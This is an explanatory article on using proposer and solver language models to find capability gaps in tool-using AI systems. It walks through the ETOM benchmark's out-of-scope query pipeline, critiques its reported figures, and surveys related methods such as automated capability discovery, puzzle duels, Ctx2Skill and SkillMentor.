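# Proposer and Solver Debate for Finding Capability Gaps in Language Models and Their Tools

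## What is a capability gap, and why use two models to look for one?

A capability gap is a task that a specified system, meaning a language model and its tools, cannot do at a specified time. Proposer and solver debate is a procedure for finding these gaps. One language model, the proposer, suggests tasks that people might want done. A second model, the solver, tries to do each task or to show that the system could do it. If the solver can do neither, the task goes on a list of capability gaps.

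### How a language model uses tools

A language model produces text, so it can describe sending an email, but other software has to send it. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page of the company's developer documentation, describes the usual arrangement. The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema that specifies its inputs. When a request calls for a tool, the model writes a structured message containing the tool's name and the inputs. Software outside the model reads the message, runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. The model then requests another call or writes its answer. It never sees the tool's code, so it has to rely on a few lines of description and the results it gets back.

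One request can take several rounds of this. For example, preparing for a meeting may mean checking a calendar, finding recent chat messages and related emails, and reading documents from an online drive (Agentic AI Foundation, *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless*, 2026).

Many such tools reach models through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers a model a group of related tools. A calendar server, for instance, might offer one tool that creates events and another that searches them. According to the MCP documentation, an application can request the definitions of a server's tools, and it runs a tool with a separate kind of request. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) counts over 950 servers in the directory for its own assistant alone.

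A tool catalogue is the fixed list of tools relative to which someone claims a gap. The best-documented use of the proposer and solver procedure relies on a catalogue of 2,375 tools from 491 servers. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2025) assembled it in *ETOM* to test tool-using models.

It is impractical for a model to read that many definitions for every request. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* reports that the definitions from a typical set of five services take up about 55,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text) before any work begins. It also reports that Claude gets worse at picking the right tool once it has more than 30 to 50 to choose from. Developers therefore use tool retrieval, which searches a catalogue for the few tools most relevant to a request and loads only those. Anthropic's version handles up to 10,000 tools. It compares the model's search terms with the names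 and descriptions of the tools and their inputs, and by default returns at most five tools.

For that request, a tool that the search doesn't return is effectively missing. An empty result looks the same whether the catalogue lacks the tool or describes it in different words. This is presumably why Anthropic advises developers to write tool descriptions in the words that users use.

### Tool gaps and model gaps

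Suppose someone asks an assistant to put a dentist's appointment in their calendar for the Friday after next. Without a calendar tool, the assistant can only tell the user what to do. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes this pattern, in which the model suggests a list of steps beginning with "open the calendar" and the user carries them out. The model may have understood the request perfectly well, but there is a tool gap, which is a capability gap that exists because no available tool, or workable chain of tools, does the task.

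A workable chain may not need a specialised tool. For example, an assistant without a calendar tool but with control of a web browser could open the calendar's web page and type in the appointment. Anthropic publishes ready-made definitions for general tools like this, covering browsers, desktops and the command line. Adding one to a catalogue closes many apparent tool gaps, at least in theory.

Even with the calendar tool, the assistant might put the appointment on the wrong Friday, although its call is well-formed and the tool creates the event exactly as instructed. If it keeps failing at requests like this one, it has a model gap, which is a capability gap that remains even when the needed tools and information are available. The definition includes information because a language model has no clock. If the conversation doesn't give today's date and no tool can supply it, nobody could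 work out which day "the Friday after next" is, and the fault lies in the set-up.

Many real failures fall between these two cases. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a tool collection called ToolUniverse, sorts failures by the layer where they arise. A service may have a feature that its programming interface leaves out. The interface may include the feature, but the wrapper, the code that presents the service to the model as a tool, may omit it or pass on only part of it. Or the wrapper may return usable output that the model misreads or cannot use. In the MCP documentation's travel example, the calendar tool is called with a title, a start date and an end date. If those are the only inputs it takes, an assistant with no other tool cannot set a reminder for an hour beforehand. This is a tool gap even though the catalogue includes a calendar tool, and whoever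 maintains the tool needs to fix it. Misread output is a model gap, which building another calendar tool would not fix.

Every gap is also relative to a model, a catalogue, a budget and a date, so a claim such as "assistants can't book appointments" means little unless it names all four. A better model may find the right Friday. A tool missing from the catalogue doesn't always mean a missing ability, because the model may be able to do the job without it. Dong and colleagues removed simple calculators and similar servers from their catalogue, reasoning that a modern model can do those jobs unaided. The budget covers the time, steps and attempts that a tester allows. When Anthropic runs tools on its own servers, for example, the loop pauses after a set number of rounds and returns unfinished work, which the developer can send back to continue. A tester who counts the pause as a failure will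 record a gap that a longer run would have closed. The date matters because both models and catalogues change within months. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that MCP calls from ChatGPT users in August 2026 ran at 98 times their January level.

### What people want gaps for

One use is testing whether a model declines out-of-scope queries, which are user requests that no tool in the catalogue can fulfil. Test builders need to keep these separate from requests that merely lack a detail. *System 1 agents* (2026) uses 307 out-of-scope requests and a separate set of 174 underspecified ones. For example, "Book the dentist" is underspecified if no day is given, and the assistant should ask which day the user wants.

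Models do badly on this kind of test. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) took tasks that models had solved, removed the tools that every successful run had relied on, and told nine models to stop if a task had become impossible. The rate at which models wrongly carried on ranged from 23.5% (GPT-5.5) to 73.9% (a small Qwen model). Carrying on wastes money and damages trust. In the paper's example of a missing payment tool, stopping early was more than ten times cheaper than trying and failing. However, these tests depend on the gaps being real. If the catalogue does contain a suitable tool, the test wrongly penalises a model that finds it and completes the task.

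Developers also want to know which tools to build next. *MCP missing capability reports*, from the product analytics company PostHog, describes an extra tool that developers can add to a server so that a model can report when the server offers nothing suitable. Each report includes the model's description of what it was trying to do. These reports reflect real demand, which is a considerable advantage over tasks invented by a proposer. But they arrive only after a user has hit the problem, whereas a proposer and a solver can go through a catalogue of tools before it has any users. The reports can also be wrong, because the model may have missed a suitable tool.

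A broader aim is to map what a model can do. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, had one model invent tasks and a way to score them, while a subject model attempted each task several times. The program logged consistent success as a discovered capability and consistent failure as a failure mode. With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 tasks different enough from one another to keep, in 25 clusters ranging from puzzles to legal interpretation. GPT-4o failed some surprisingly simple tasks. Asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalize each one and change "dog" to "cat", it did the first two but left "dog" unchanged. The task requires no tool, so a consistent failure on it would be a model gap.

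Which gaps are worth finding therefore depends on the purpose of the search. A developer choosing what to build can ignore the dog, while someone mapping a model's abilities may care almost entirely about cases like it.

### Why one model checks another

The simplest way to get a list of gaps would be to ask a model what it cannot do. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested something close to this in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* They asked each model to estimate its probability of success on each of 1,140 short programming tasks before trying it, and separately had the model do the task. Every model overestimated itself, though most could tell the tasks they would solve from those they would fail somewhat better than chance. Starting a task didn't reliably improve the estimates. On longer software tasks, all the Claude Sonnet models in the study grew more overconfident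 as they worked.

Those models are a generation or more old, but newer ones don't seem much better at describing themselves. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, how they would behave in nine evaluations, then compared the answers with the models' actual behavior. The average correlation was 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Most of the evaluations concern conduct, such as giving way under pressure, and relate only indirectly to ability. On the one that measures ability, the correlation was 0.06, while the average measured performance of the other models predicted the same results with a correlation of 0.83. Other models' results therefore predict fairly well which subjects a model will find hard, but its own description of itself does not.

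An overconfident model asked to list its own limits will probably list too few. If it has thousands of tools, it can also list tasks the system can already do, because it fails to recall or was never shown the right tool. Splitting the work between a proposer and a solver addresses this second problem. The solver receives one claimed gap at a time and tries to disprove it, which is a much narrower task than surveying its own limits. The result is also easier to check, because a single tool or chain of tools that does the task refutes the claim.

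The first problem remains, because a solver can strike entries off the proposer's list but can't add gaps the proposer missed. The solver is also a language model, liable to the same overconfidence. If it declares a task covered because a tool's description sounds about right, a real gap disappears from the list.

The procedure is a loop that starts when the proposer suggests a task, such as getting a paper letter delivered to an address across town. The solver looks for a way to do it with the stated model and catalogue, perhaps by finding a tool that orders printing and postage. A judge, either a model or a person, then decides whether the solver's answer covers the task. If it doesn't, the task is recorded as a capability gap; otherwise it is dropped. The proposer then suggests another task. Versions differ most in what the solver does. In ETOM it argues from tool descriptions without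 running anything, whereas the subject model of Lu and colleagues attempts the tasks.

Some of the gaps the loop records will be false gaps, meaning that existing capabilities can do the task or that the task is faulty. The most obvious source is an overlooked tool. For example, the catalogue may list the letter-posting tool under "direct mail fulfilment", and a search for "send a letter" may return five email tools instead.

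However good the search is, failing a faulty task reveals nothing about the system, because nobody could pass it. For example, the proposer may write a task that requires an appointment on 30 February, leaves out a necessary address, or has a scoring rule that rejects a correct answer.

The remaining source is a poorly elicited model. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, budget and training that a tester uses to draw out what a model can do, and small differences in it can change the result. Anthropic says that Claude calls the company's own command-line and file-editing tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same thing, because the company trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with those exact tool definitions. The same model may therefore fail a task through one interface and succeed through another, and a tester who tried only the first would wrongly record a gap in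 the model.

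## How does the proposer and solver procedure work, step by step?

ETOM has five levels. On Levels 1 and 2, a model picks a single tool, and on Levels 3 and 4, it plans a chain of tools from one server or several. On Level 5, it gets an out-of-scope query, which it should decline. For the first four levels, Dong and colleagues could start from real tools and have a language model write requests for them. That doesn't work for Level 5, where the right tool is missing by design, so they had two models look for tasks that the catalogue doesn't cover.

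The benchmark first appeared as MSC-Bench in October 2025 and was published under its present name in March 2026. In the Level 5 procedure, a language model first summarises what the tools in the catalogue can do. A proposer and a solver then look for kinds of task that fall outside the summary. Next, another prompt turns those gaps into user requests. Finally, a judge compares each request with the tools themselves.

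The example throughout is a user's request that an assistant switch on the living-room lights and set the temperature to 22°C. Dong and colleagues print this request, the gap it belongs to (smart home control) and the correct response, which is to decline. They don't print a log of how the request came about, so the example's stages before the final answer are a reconstruction from the published prompts.

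### Summarising the catalogue

The first stage reduces 2,375 tool descriptions to a list short enough for the debate. Software converts each description into an embedding, a long list of numbers that serves as coordinates. Descriptions with similar meanings get nearby coordinates, so a tool that creates a repository should be close to one that starts a new code project.

An algorithm called HDBSCAN then looks for places where the points crowd together. For each point it measures the distance to the point's k-th nearest neighbour. This is the core distance, which is small in crowded regions and large in sparse ones. It then redefines the distance between any two points a and b as

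max(core(a), core(b), d(a, b)),

where d(a, b) is the ordinary distance. The new measure pushes isolated points further from everything else and leaves the spacing in crowded regions more or less alone. Next, the algorithm joins all the points into one network, using the shortest connections it can, and cuts the connections one by one, starting with the longest. The network breaks into smaller and smaller groups, and HDBSCAN keeps the groups that hold together over the widest range of cuts. Nobody has to choose the number of groups in advance, which is convenient for a catalogue this varied.

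HDBSCAN also leaves points in sparse regions out of every group and marks them as noise. This is a drawback here because unusual tools are the most likely to be left out. If the catalogue had only one tool for switching lights, HDBSCAN could mark it as noise, and information about it might never reach the solver. Dong and colleagues don't report how many tools fell outside every group or what they did with them.

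A language model then reads the descriptions in each group and writes a short label for what the tools have in common. The example in the prompt is "Manage Git Repositories" (Git is a system for tracking versions of code). In the lights example, this stage presumably produced no label about homes or lighting. The closest label might have been about weather data or objects in 3D scenes, since the catalogue includes a server for the 3D modelling program Blender.

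### Proposing tasks and challenging the gaps

The proposer is Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model that Meta released in 2024. Dong and colleagues ask it to play a product manager for a general-purpose assistant and list 100 categories of digital tasks that users commonly want done. Their examples include "Travel Planning" and "Food & Local Services".

The proposer's prompt contains no tools, capability labels or instruction to propose impossible tasks. Llama-3-8B therefore only lists things people want, and the later steps identify which of them the catalogue lacks. This makes some sense, because a model asked for impossible tasks might well propose ones nobody would ask an assistant to do, such as telepathy. The drawback is that the categories are very broad. "Travel Planning" includes both looking up a train and obtaining a visa, and a catalogue could easily support one but not the other.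 For the lights, the proposer probably listed something like "Smart Home Control", because a gap of that name appears in the results.

The next step checks whether existing capabilities can already do each task. It is the least documented part of the procedure. Dong and colleagues print the prompts for the steps around it but none for this one, and they don't name a model. The check may not use a language model. A program could, for instance, measure how similar each category's embedding is to those of the capability labels and mark the category as solvable if the similarity exceeds some threshold. The check comes before the solver, so a category wrongly marked as solvable presumably drops out without any debate.

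The task next goes to the solver, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which ETOM calls the Red Team. The prompt includes the task and a statement that a proposer AI claims it is impossible. Llama-3-8B made no such claim, so the wording presumably reflects the result of the solvability check. GPT-4.1 also receives the capabilities that seem most relevant to the task, and it may use only those to argue that the task can be done.

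The argument must follow two rules. First, a capability counts only if its main function applies directly to the task. The prompt's example of cheating is claiming that a hashing tool, which turns data into a fixed-length code, can handle "booking IDs". Second, a solution must be a simple workflow that a user would find helpful, without speculative chains of more than two or three capabilities. GPT-4.1 then decides whether a valid, practical challenge exists. If it finds none, and the earlier check also failed, the task becomes a capability gap. The proposer never replies, so this is a debate only in a loose sense.

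Without the rules, a fluent model with a list of software abilities could argue that almost anything is possible, and if the solver won every argument there would be no gaps to report. But the rules also tilt the outcome, because Dong and colleagues tell GPT-4.1 to be a skeptical engineer and "NOT a creative writer". It will therefore tend to give up in doubtful cases, and each time it does, the list of gaps gets longer. The limit on chains bars only long chains that are speculative, but a model could easily read it as a flat limit of three. That would conflict with the rest of the benchmark, because Level 3 includes tasks that take seven steps.

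The solver doesn't run any tools, so a broken tool looks the same as a working one. ETOM doesn't run tools anywhere else either. When a ReAct agent, one of the agent types under test, picks a tool, the software counts the call as a success if the tool exists on the chosen server.

In the lights example, GPT-4.1 would have received the claim that smart home control is impossible, along with the nearest capability labels. It might have considered a tool that runs commands on a computer, which could in principle send a signal to a networked bulb. It would probably have rejected that tool under the rule of direct relevance, because running commands is not the same as controlling a home, and the gap would have remained.

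### Turning gaps into requests

The third stage turns category labels, such as "Smart Home Control", into specific requests that a user might type. A model takes on a persona, such as a student or a business analyst, is told that the assistant cannot handle a certain category, and writes requests in that category. The program divides a fixed number of candidate requests evenly among the personas.

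The personas are meant to vary the requests. Given the same gap, a student might want the lamp dimmed during an online lecture, while an analyst might want the office lights off at seven. The published material doesn't link the living-room request to a persona, and it could have come from either of these.

This stage also introduces a new source of error, because the solver accepted a gap for the whole category, but some requests within it are easy. For example, "Which smart thermostats cost less than $100?" is about smart homes but needs only a web search. The model has no reason to notice this, since its prompt includes the claim that the assistant cannot do this kind of thing.

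### Checking each request against the tools

The last stage is meant to catch such mistakes. Software retrieves tools whose descriptions resemble the request. A judge then identifies the user's main goal, checks whether any of the tools is designed for it, and, if not, considers whether generic tools could plausibly help. The judge labels the request "Directly Solvable", "Partially Solvable" or "Out-of-Scope". Dong and colleagues keep only the requests that are definitively out of scope, so they presumably discard the partially solvable ones too.

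This check is harder for a gap to pass than the solver's, because the judge has to consider indirectly relevant capabilities that GPT-4.1 had to ignore. For example, if a browser tool could open a lighting company's web page and click a switch there, that should be enough for "Partially Solvable". However, the judge can only consider tools that the search returns, and the search may miss a browser tool because its description is more likely to mention pages and clicks than lamps. Dong and colleagues retrieve ten tools per request for the comparable check on Level 2, but they don't give a number for Level 5 or name the model that acts as judge.

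For the living-room request, a search might return tools for objects in a 3D scene and a weather service that reports temperatures. A competent judge would answer "Out-of-Scope" because neither can change anything in an actual room.

The record gives the correct response to the request as "no" for the server and "no" for the tool. Its stated reason is that lights and heating belong to the physical world, outside the "digital MCP ecosystem". That goes further than the procedure can support. Smart bulbs take commands over a network, and the four stages could show at most that none of these 2,375 tools sends them. Larger collections may contain tools that do. One of them, MCP-Flow, has 11,536 tools, according to *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026).

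### What the procedure produced

The procedure produced 31 capability gaps and 91 out-of-scope queries. Of these queries, 28 concern the physical world, such as controlling lights, printers and cameras, and 22 concern real-time sensing, such as recognising speech or faces as they occur. Together they make up more than half of the out-of-scope queries, which is a little surprising because the proposer was asked for digital tasks. Perhaps a catalogue of this size covers most broad categories of ordinary office work, and what remains is tasks that software alone cannot do.

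If the proposer's list of 100 categories was the only one, and each gap corresponds to one category, then 69 categories were dropped during the procedure. Dong and colleagues don't report how many the solvability check removed, how many were dropped because of GPT-4.1's arguments, how many candidate requests the personas wrote or how many the judge rejected. Without these numbers, nobody can tell how much the solver contributed. GPT-4.1's arguments might have removed only four of the 69 categories, or as many as 65. Running the pipeline again without the solver would have helped to show its effect, but the results don't include that comparison.

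People inspected only 100 of the benchmark's 2,075 tasks. If they sampled uniformly, about four came from the 91 queries in Level 5, which is too few to reveal much about that level. If nine of the 91 were false gaps, a random sample of four would miss all nine about two times in three. Even if the inspectors found all four queries sound, an error rate of around half would still be just about compatible with that result.

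Inspectors also checked 200 entries for offensive content, which has no bearing on whether the gaps are real. They were graduate students and research assistants, according to the checklist that Dong and colleagues submitted with the paper. Other levels received more thorough human checks. Validators spent ten hours refining the sets of interchangeable tools for Level 2, and someone examined every Level 4 task individually. The Level 5 pipeline lists no human step of its own, though one would arguably help most there, because a person can recognise a sensible request at a glance but can't confirm that a tool is missing without searching the catalogue.

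### How agents handled the requests

Dong and colleagues then tested whether agents turn these queries down. An agent here is a language model plus the software that finds tools for it, and they tried four designs:

- ReAct has the model reason, choose a tool, look at the result and repeat.
- ToolShed rewrites the request in several ways, searches the whole catalogue with each version and ranks what it finds.
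- MCP-Zero picks likely servers first and searches only within those.
- Hybrid combines MCP-Zero's way of phrasing the request with ToolShed's search.

Only the exact "no" and "no" response counts as a correct rejection.

The scores ranged from 14.28% (13 of the 91 queries) for Hybrid with Llama-3-8B to 81.31% (74 queries) for ToolShed with GPT-4.1. The underlying model seems to matter more than the search design, since ToolShed scored only 27.40% with Llama-3-8B. Dong and colleagues similarly write that correct rejection mostly comes from the model's own reasoning, because none of the agents has an explicit mechanism for detecting that the catalogue falls short. Their description of the agents makes this less clear-cut, as ToolShed, MCP-Zero and Hybrid all include a "self-reflection" step that allows the agent to reject a request.

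The agents see only a few search results before rejecting a request, although in theory they should first examine every tool in the catalogue. They can still do well on a query about living-room lights, because chatbots usually can't operate light switches, and a model may decline on that basis without learning anything about these 2,375 tools. A request for an obscure but entirely digital service would better test the agent's knowledge of its catalogue.

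### GPT-4.1 on both sides of the test

GPT-4.1 got the best score, but it also helped set the answers. As the solver, it decided which tasks counted as gaps, and it had earlier helped decide which servers entered the catalogue. When tested as an agent, it is likely to repeat its earlier judgments. If it overlooks the same suitable tool in both roles, it gains a point, while a different model that finds the tool loses one.

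There is good evidence that this doesn't explain most of the score. An agent running on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, scored 76.92% (70 of the 91 queries), although Qwen3-8B has no stated role in building Level 5. A difference of four queries could easily be chance. Being the proposer didn't help Llama-3-8B either, since an agent running on it got the lowest score. That makes sense, as the proposer only suggests topics and doesn't decide which of them become gaps.

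GPT-4.1 may still have gained a smaller advantage from helping to make the labels. Without that advantage, it might have scored below Qwen3-8B, and the results can't rule this out. An agent can also get a high rejection score just by being reluctant to use tools. An agent that always answered "no" would get 100% on Level 5 and fail every other level, so the rejection scores mean little unless they are read alongside the scores for the other levels.

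### Different reasons for answering "no"

Parts of ETOM's agent software treat requests that need no tool the same way as requests that need a tool the catalogue lacks. An assistant should answer the first kind, such as "What is the capital of France?", and decline the second, such as "Turn on the lights."

ToolShed, MCP-Zero and Hybrid all begin by sorting requests into those that need tools and those that call for ordinary conversation. The sorting prompt sensibly counts any action that changes something in the outside world as needing a tool, so the living-room request should go on to the search. But Dong and colleagues describe ToolShed's conversational route as "Level 5 handling", and in their account of the ReAct agent, they describe genuine Level 5 cases as queries that don't require tools, which is the opposite of what the level is for. ReAct's planning prompt likewise uses one status,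 "finish", both for requests that need no tool and for problems that the available tools cannot solve. A later check looks at the model's reasoning and whether it tried to call anything.

An agent could therefore mistake the request about the lights for small talk and still get credit for rejecting it without searching. It's unclear how often this happened, partly because Dong and colleagues don't explain how a conversational reply becomes the required pair of "no" answers.

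One of their examples is a request to listen to a conversation in the next room and summarise it. The explanation for rejecting it mentions privacy as well as the lack of real-time hearing. A model that refuses to eavesdrop on principle gives the same response as one that has checked and found that it has no microphone. Recording the agent's reason alongside its answer would distinguish these cases.

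### Two scores for the same agent

The last problem is that ToolShed with Llama-3-8B seems to have two different Level 5 scores. It scored 27.40% in the main results, but what looks like the same configuration scored 14.56% in a separate experiment where Dong and colleagues varied ToolShed's settings one at a time. The two configurations seem to be the same because their Level 3 and Level 4 scores match to two decimal places (74.34% and 50.77%).

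Random variation between runs is one possible cause, since language models don't always give the same answer twice. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) cites work by Bhat and colleagues in which repeated runs of a single tool-calling setup differed by as much as 18.9 points, more than the 12.84-point gap here. But a fresh run would be very unlikely to reproduce the other two scores exactly, so variation could explain the gap only if Level 5 alone was rerun, which is possible. Dong and colleagues answer yes to the checklist question on whether the paper gives error bars and makes clear if it reports a single run, but they point only to their accuracy measures, which don't establish either.

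The arithmetic suggests another explanation. A percentage score has to correspond to a whole number of queries. The scores of 14.28%, 76.92% and 81.31% in the main results all do so for a set of 91. The Level 5 scores from the settings experiment do not, but every one of them fits a set of 103:

| Level 5 score in the settings experiment | Correct answers if there were 91 queries | Correct answers if there were 103 queries |
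|---|---|---|
| 4.85% | 4.41 | 5.00 |
| 10.67% | 9.71 | 10.99 |
| 11.65% | 10.60 | 12.00 |
| 12.62% | 11.48 | 13.00 |
| 13.59% | 12.37 | 14.00 |
| 14.56% | 13.25 | 15.00 |

The settings experiment seems to have used a different set of queries, perhaps an earlier version of Level 5. That can't fully explain the difference if the final 91 queries are what remained of the 103 after pruning. ToolShed got 15 right on the larger set, so even if all 15 were kept, it would score only 16.5% on the 91. In that case something else must also have differed, such as the wording of the queries, the scoring or random variation between runs. The 27.40% is also slightly off, since 25 correct answers out of 91 would be 27.47%. The paper has other errors of this sort, such as giving Llama-3-8B's best Level 3 score as 74.34% in one place and 84.34% in another.

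None of this undermines the broad finding that some agents reject most of these queries and others reject very few. But differences of about ten points between agents are too small to support strong conclusions.

If the odd denominator is right, the effects of the settings are small too. When the search returned one tool instead of five, with the other settings unchanged, correct rejections fell from 12 to 5. This is surprising, because an agent with fewer candidates might be expected to refuse more often. Perhaps the agent treats a single search result as a recommendation, but a difference of seven queries is weak evidence for that.

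### Repeating the test

These results are from 2025, and the models tested are now old. GPT-4.1 was the strongest, and most of the others were small open-weight models like Llama-3-8B. Current models would very probably do better, although the 2026 results from Cheng and colleagues suggest that the weakness remains.

Nobody seems to have publicly rerun Level 5 on newer models, and access to the data may be one obstacle. Dong and colleagues say they won't publish the full dataset, for privacy and intellectual property reasons, although elsewhere in the paper they invite others to use "our released dataset". Their printed prompts are enough to build a similar pipeline, but repeating this one exactly would also require the missing solvability check, the clustering settings and the number of capabilities that GPT-4.1 was allowed to see.

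Money is less of an obstacle, since the whole benchmark cost about $500 to build. Replacing the solver as well as the agents would be particularly useful, because a stronger solver with the same catalogue might find workable solutions for some of the 31 gaps. If it did, the correct answer to every query written for those gaps would change.

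## Where do the proposed tasks come from, and what do they miss?

ETOM gives its proposer no feedback on the categories it suggests. Other projects show the proposer a record of earlier tasks, or reward it when the solver fails. These choices affect how many failures the proposer finds and whether those failures matter.

### Building on an archive

Lu and colleagues call their proposer the scientist. It works from an archive that begins with trivial tasks, such as repeating "Hello, world!" exactly. In each round, the scientist receives one earlier task that the subject model passed, along with summaries of several others, and writes a new task as a short Python program. The program contains instructions, a scoring function and two versions of the task. If the task has a single right answer, the function can check for it directly. Otherwise it uses GPT-4o to judge whether the answer succeeds.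 The scientist can then revise its work up to five times, using the subject's results each time to fix mistakes in the task or change the difficulty.

Each new task then goes through a novelty filter. Software turns the task's description into an embedding and finds the five most similar tasks in the archive. GPT-4o then decides whether the new task is "interestingly new" compared with those five. When GPT-4o played both roles, 1,330 tasks passed the filter.

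GPT-4o failed about 143 of the tasks, or 11%, judging by the success rates Lu and colleagues give for each of the 25 clusters. The run cost about $450, or roughly $3 per apparent failure. Many of the failures were in mathematics and puzzles, including 14 of the 31 tasks in advanced mathematical reasoning and 31 of the 104 in puzzle-solving. GPT-4o failed none of the 41 legal tasks or the 61 tasks involving dialogue and social situations.

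Those perfect scores are a little suspicious, because GPT-4o also judged the open-ended answers. Lu and colleagues checked its verdicts with a survey of online workers, who considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The judge agreed with the workers fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.86. (F1 combines the share of the judge's passes that the workers accepted with the share of the workers' passes that the judge also gave. A perfect score is 1.) The judge was slightly too lenient, and agreement was worst on the hardest tasks. As tasks got harder, GPT-4o's success rate fell sharply according to the workers but hardly changed according to the judge. The list of failures therefore probably includes too few hard tasks. The workers aren't a strong check either, since they had at most two minutes per task, which isn't long to assess a contract or a proof.

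The judge also marked some correct answers wrong, which adds false gaps to the list. When asked to solve 2x² + 3x − 5 = 0, GPT-4o correctly answered 1 and −2.5, but the judge marked the answer wrong.

The proposed tasks depend heavily on the choice of scientist. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 proposed tasks for GPT-4o, again over 5,000 rounds, 2,873 of them passed the novelty filter, more than twice as many as before. But more than a fifth of these belong to clusters with "quantum" in their names, such as quantum-inspired music composition, which very few people need help with. The scientist's instructions are to propose creative tasks that could reveal surprising capabilities or failures, not tasks that users want. ETOM's prompt instead emphasizes what users want.

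All of these tasks are text exercises, and the prompt forbids the scientist to use the internet or the file system, so the method can't find tool gaps.

### Writing puzzles to beat an opponent

An opponent gives the proposer a reason to write harder tasks. Henniger and Poesia (2026), in *The Token Games*, had 18 models challenge each other to duels. In each round, the proposer writes a puzzle as a Python function that returns true or false, and the solver has to find an input for which it returns true. For instance, a function might accept only a whole number above 1,000 whose square ends in 444. (One answer is 1,038.)

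The proposer must supply its own solution to each puzzle and loses the round if that solution is wrong. If the solution is right, the proposer wins when the solver fails, and the round is a draw when the solver also succeeds. A solver's failure therefore counts only if the puzzle has a known answer, which rules out impossible tasks.

Writing a puzzle that met both conditions was hard. The solver won a round if it solved the puzzle or if the proposer's own solution was wrong. Over 918 duels of 14 rounds each, the proposer's solution was wrong in 28.2% of rounds and the opponent solved the puzzle in 55.6%, so the proposer won about 16%. GPT-5.5 solved 97.6% of the valid puzzles it faced and won 98.3% of its rounds as solver, but it won only 38.2% of its rounds as proposer. GPT-5.4 was the best in both roles and the only model to win more than half its rounds as proposer (60.4%).

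Good solvers tend to be good proposers. The rank correlation between the two win rates is 0.81, where 1 would mean that the models ranked in exactly the same order in both roles. A model can still do much better in one role than the other. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 69.5% of valid puzzles but won only 1.8% of its rounds as proposer. ETOM used a small model as the proposer, which may be enough for listing categories but probably not for writing specific, difficult tasks.

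Henniger and Poesia also asked each proposer to solve its own puzzles again without its notes. At least one of the two models, proposer or opponent, solved 95.0% of the valid puzzles. Opponents solved about 77%, so proposers solved nearly four in five of the puzzles their opponents had failed. Most of the opponents' failures therefore show a real difference between the two models on that puzzle, at least on the attempts they made.

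A proposer can beat an opponent without finding a weakness that matters. About half of the puzzles GPT-5.5 proposed involve cryptography, and about half of GPT-5.4's involve hashing. A hash is easy to compute but hard to reverse, so a proposer can choose an answer, compute its hash and challenge the opponent to recover the answer. Three other models that tried all the puzzles solved only 36% of those involving HMAC, a type of keyed hash, but 94% of those about manipulating digits. A developer who wants a better assistant would learn little from the HMAC failures.

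The format also limits tasks to those whose answers a short program can check and that the proposer can do itself. A proposer can't show a solution to a task that no tool in the catalogue can do, so the duel can't find tool gaps.

### Learning from the solver's failures

Models in the duels receive the results of earlier rounds and make some use of them. Opponents solved 594 of the 918 puzzles from the first turn but only 490 of those from the last turn. Other systems are built around this kind of adjustment.

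*From Context to Skills* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Ctx2Skill. The proposer, called the challenger, reads a long document and writes five tasks about it, each with a list of criteria. The solver, called the reasoner, reads the same document and attempts the tasks. A judge passes an answer only if it meets every criterion. Other models then turn the failures into notes that help the solver next time, and the successes into notes on how the proposer can write harder tasks. The cycle runs five times per document, and only the notes change, not the models.

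The notes were tested on CL-bench, a set of 1,899 expert-written tasks about unfamiliar documents. GPT-4.1 solved 11.1% of the tasks without notes and 16.5% with them. It solved only 13.8% when the proposer received no notes of its own, so adapting the proposer seems to help.

The proposer can adapt too far, though. Si and colleagues describe an "adversarial collapse", in which the proposer concentrates on the solver's last remaining weaknesses and writes increasingly extreme tasks that no longer represent the document. The solver's notes then fill up with advice about odd cases. GPT-4.1 solved 15.9% of CL-bench with the notes from the first cycle and 14.7% with those from the fifth. The difference is only about 23 tasks, but the score never rose from one cycle to the next. These scores are indirect evidence about the tasks, since they measure the notes, and longer notes might be worse for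 other reasons.

To fix this, they save the hardest failure and the easiest success from each cycle. They retest every version of the notes on both sets and keep the version with the highest product of the two success rates. This method produced the 16.5% figure. Someone looking for gaps could similarly keep the failures from every cycle, because the latest ones may not be the most important.

Ctx2Skill improves its proposer with written advice. Bao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SkillMentor*, train theirs with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that highly rewarded outputs become more likely. The proposer, or mentor, is a small Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. It explores a simulated set of apps and their tools, then writes eight tasks. The solver attempts each one, and so does a stronger reference model. If their scores are s_solver and s_reference, both between 0 and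 1, the proposer's reward for the task is

max(0, s_reference − s_solver).

If the reference model scores 0.9 and the solver 0.2, the proposer earns 0.7. If both fail, it earns nothing. This discourages faulty tasks, since both models should fail to book an appointment on 30 February. But both also use the same tools, so a task that needs a missing tool earns nothing either. The reward therefore directs the proposer only towards model gaps that the reference model doesn't share. A possible weakness is that the reference model appears to grade its own attempts, and scores that are too high would create false gaps.

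After each batch, the mentor writes a note about the task with the largest difference in scores, and keeps the note if the solver then does much better on that task. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, these notes raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter solver from 24.4% to 35.1%. Notes from the untrained mentor raised it to 29.5%, and notes from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger model that also lacked this training, raised it to 33.5%. When Bao and colleagues trained the mentor without the reward for finding failures, accuracy was only 29.2%. The training seems to have made the mentor better at finding failures worth fixing. Across three solvers and two benchmarks, the average relative gain was 44.2%.

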